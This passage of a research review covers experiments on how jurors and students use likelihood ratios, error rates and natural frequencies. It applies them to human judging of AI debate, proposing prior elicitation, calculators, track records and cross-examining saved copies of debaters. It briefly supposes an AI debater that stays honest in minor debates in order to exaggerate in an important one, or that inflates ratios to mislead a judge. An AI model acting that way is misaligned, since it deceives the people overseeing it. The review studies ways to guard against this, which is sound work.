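An expert could instead tell jurors how often examiners get such decisions right. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in the experiment that used five likelihood ratios for a fingerprint. In place of a ratio, about half of the 738 participants read that an examiner had declared a match and how examiners had done in a test with 200 pairs of prints. In the strongest version, examiners correctly said "match" for 99 of the 100 matching pairs and wrongly said it for 1 of the 100 non-matching pairs. In the weaker versions, they were right 88%, 75%, 63% or 50% of the time.

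People's ratings of whether the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the likelihood ratio. Their ratings of guilt rose with accuracy too, but not reliably with the ratio.

However, the records made the task easier. For someone who starts at even odds, the correct ratings for the five records are 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% and 99%, so repeating each record's accuracy gives the right answer. For the five ratios, the correct ratings are 83% for the weakest and at least 98% for the rest, which leaves little room for ratings to rise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets weren't equally strong. People do respond to a record, but they might not understand it better than an equally strong ratio.

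A second experiment, with 499 people, combined the ratio with information about examiners' accuracy. Participants who heard only a ratio of 5.5 million rated the likelihood that the print was the defendant's at 84% on average. Those who also learned that examiners were right only 63% of the time gave an average of 66%, close to the 63% from people who learned only about the examiners' accuracy. The participants who heard both were right to discount the ratio, given how often the examiners made mistakes.

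Earlier studies had found that people make poor use of error rates. In a 1995 study by Koehler and colleagues, telling people that the chance of a human error was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50 had no effect on verdicts. Nance and Morris found that information about fairly high laboratory error rates, if it affected jurors at all, made them more willing to convict. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that their participants did better because they read an explanation of how the test worked as well as a percentage.

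A record can also supply a measured likelihood ratio. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2011 test in which fingerprint experts declared a match for 409 of 444 pairs of prints from the same finger and 3 of 444 pairs from different fingers. A declared match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 136 (409 divided by 3). But Morrison and colleagues object that such rates describe yes-or-no decisions. If a method produces likelihood ratios, researchers should check how those ratios perform on cases with known answers.

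### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts from a single population that keep the base rate, such as "10 of 1,000 people are infected, and 8 of those 10 test positive". *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) illustrates them with a DNA profile that 1 person in a million has. In a population of 10 million, about 10 people have the profile. If the laboratory reports a false match for 0.3% of everyone else, about 30,000 people without the profile would appear to match. With no other evidence, a man reported to match therefore has a 10 in 30,010 chance of having the profile.

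In one study, 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany read two realistic rape case files. The DNA testimony was given as probabilities in one file and as natural frequencies in the other. For each file, participants estimated the chance that the defendant had the DNA profile and the chance that he had left the sample. Only one student and a few professionals answered correctly with probabilities, compared with about 40–50% of the students and 70–75% of the professionals with natural frequencies.

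Guilty verdicts were also 50% to 100% more common when the testimony used probabilities rather than natural frequencies, probably because people overestimated the chance that the defendant was the source. Most wrong answers either repeated a number from the testimony or subtracted such a number from 100%. People who succeeded with natural frequencies still couldn't solve the equivalent problem in probabilities, so the counts helped them solve one case but didn't teach them the general method.

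These problems involved one test result. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, also used problems with two results in a row, which form a short evidence chain. They asked 329 medical and psychology students about a virus that infects 10 of every 1,000 people. The test is positive for 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others, so someone who tests positive once has an 8 in 103 chance of being infected.

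To account for a second positive result, students using natural frequencies had to convert the counts to percentages and apply them again, which leaves about 6 infected people and 9 uninfected people. With a likelihood ratio of 8, they only had to multiply the odds by 8 twice, from 10:990 to 80:990 and then to 640:990. Both methods give about a 40% chance of infection.

| Question | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds and ratios |
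|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Ratios worked better for the chain, but almost nine in ten students still got it wrong. Even with natural frequencies, 76% of people failed problems with only one test, according to a meta-analysis that Schulz and colleagues cite.

The students also found the ratios harder to understand, yet they rated the test as more accurate when its description used ratios. Similarly, Koehler's mock jurors were more persuaded by a ratio than by an equivalent frequency.

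Other researchers have had more success with problems that involve several tests. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 64 medical students worked on problems with up to three tests. Schulz and colleagues point out that earlier studies supplied the counts people needed, which made the problems easier. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) report in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* that drawing the counts as a branching tree can also help. They considered both the speed and the accuracy of 111 medical students.

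A debater could supply the counts for the judge. Take 10,000 crashes like the one in the example, and suppose that the first clue, a crash within minutes of an update, appears in 80% of update crashes and 20% of hardware crashes:

| Crashes that fit the evidence so far | Caused by updates | Caused by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Began minutes after the update | 800 | 1,800 |
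| Log also names a changed file | 400 | 180 |
| Servers without the update also kept running | 240 | 36 |

Updates caused 240 of the remaining 276 crashes, or 87%, the same answer that multiplying the ratios gives. The table also makes overlapping evidence easier to notice, because the last row includes only crashes that already fit the first two clues.

### Software that does the arithmetic

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each event. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, give the example of a delayed journey. There is a 40% chance of traffic, which causes a delay 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of rain, which causes one 60% of the time. If nothing else causes delays, the probability of a delay is:

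1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 67%

If the user tells the software that there is no traffic, it lowers this to 48%.

*BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes a system that helps beginners build such networks. It includes short courses, step-by-step guidance and a tool that explains the finished network in words. Cruz and colleagues tested a single-user version on 59 people, who had two and a half hours for each of three difficult problems. Those with the software earned 48% of the marks on the required questions, compared with 20% for people given only general training in probability and a blank document. The software group also had three and a half hours of training instead of one and a half, which may explain part of the gain.

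*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the full system on 256 people. Teams of six to nine used the software and discussed their work anonymously, while others worked alone with ordinary office software. The teams did better on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. This comparison can't separate the software's benefit from that of teamwork.

The problems tested for mistakes that also cause errors in probability chains. In one, two pieces of evidence were likely to share errors, like two medical tests of the same type. Another involved "explaining away". For example, a wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained makes the sprinkler less likely again. People often fail to make this second adjustment, which the software makes automatically.

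### Whether the inputs are right

Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines whatever numbers people enter. Their problems stated all the probabilities, so participants never had to decide whether to believe them. The experiments with natural frequencies also supplied the numbers. In a debate, the two sides often disagree about the numbers themselves.

Even experts with no debate to win can estimate probabilities badly. In a study that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners' estimates of how common particular features were were off by 20 percentage points on average. If 30% of people write a letter a certain way and an examiner says 10%, a match seems to have a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 3.3, and no chart or calculator would reveal the mistake.

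Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have warned that an expert's likelihood ratio can bring personal preference into testimony. Lund and Iyer (2022) add in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that many texts cover how experts should produce a ratio, but few cover how recipients should use it.

A calculation aid could also make it easier to mislead judges with false inputs, unless something else helps them challenge those inputs. People tend to discount large ratios, which gives them some protection against exaggeration, but a calculator would apply an inflated ratio in full.

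### Proposals for debate

These results suggest several changes to the debate format. Nobody appears to have tested these changes with AI debaters and human judges, so they are only proposals.

The judge could state prior odds before hearing either side's evidence. This would make it harder for a debater to hide a favourable prior in its final probability, and a judge who had written down prior odds of 1 to 9 might be less likely to mistake a likelihood ratio of 60 for the final odds. But a judge who knows nothing about the subject may have no sensible basis for choosing a prior, and might later stick to a bad one. The debaters would sometimes have to argue about the prior first.

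A calculator could then do the multiplication and show the result as both odds and counts. The judge could change any disputed number and see how much the result changes. To limit the damage from inflated ratios, the calculator could stay off until the opponent has had a chance to challenge them.

Each debater could also have to defend two things that are not visible in a product of probabilities. For every new item, they would say how probable it is given all the earlier ones, so that the opponent could point out any overlap. They would also have to consider causes other than the two being debated. Suppose the judge moves 5 of the 90 percentage points for hardware faults to "something else", and this unknown cause is as likely as an update to produce the evidence. The probability that the update was to blame then falls from 87% to 61%.

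Finally, the judge could see each debater's record from earlier debates with known answers. Suppose a debater claimed a ratio above 100 in 90 of the 100 debates where its answer was true and in 60 of the 100 where it was false. Such a claim by itself should then count as a ratio of only 1.5 (90/60). The judge would still have to look at the evidence behind it. A debater could also build a good record by being honest in minor debates and then exaggerate in an important one, which the fingerprint examiners had no reason to do.

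UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes further experiments that could help with numbers. One would study cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language. It requires questioning an earlier version of a debater, which researchers can't fully reproduce with people. With an AI, the judge could question a copy saved before the debater knew that the log would matter, and ask how often hardware faults put a changed file's name in the log. If the debater later gave a more convenient figure, the judge would see the change.

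The agenda also suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated human judges, which might work better than a simple vote. It lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants as future work.

### Advice for future experiments

Morrison and colleagues recommend asking participants for odds as an open number rather than a percentage or a choice from a list. For example, people could enter a number of 1 or more in one of two boxes, depending on which hypothesis they favour, so that the scale has no upper limit. They also recommend asking the same people before and after they receive the evidence.

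The case should also lead people to start well away from even odds, so that researchers can tell correct updating from the prosecutor's fallacy. The experiment with videoed testimony may have accidentally encouraged even odds. Participants first said which hypothesis was more likely, and those who answered "equally likely" were recorded as giving odds of 1 to 1.

To test for the suspected step between ratios of 100 and 450, an experiment could start from prior odds of 1 to 20 and use two ratios on each side of the step:

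| Stated ratio | Correct final odds | Final odds after the prosecutor's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 80 | 4 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 600 to 1 |
| 6,000 | 300 to 1 | 6,000 to 1 |

If the step is real, people will treat 20 and 80 much alike, and 600 and 6,000 much alike, with a jump in between.

Nearly all the earlier studies used only ratios that favoured the prosecution, so the review also recommends testing ratios that favour the defence. It suggests presenting testimony on video with a written transcript, and testing groups as well as individuals, because real jurors deliberate together. It advises researchers to leave out case details that aren't needed to set the prior odds, since these can change how much people trust the ratio. A simple case like this can test whether judges understand a number, but researchers would have to add an opponent who challenges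 the number to test whether judges can spot a false one.
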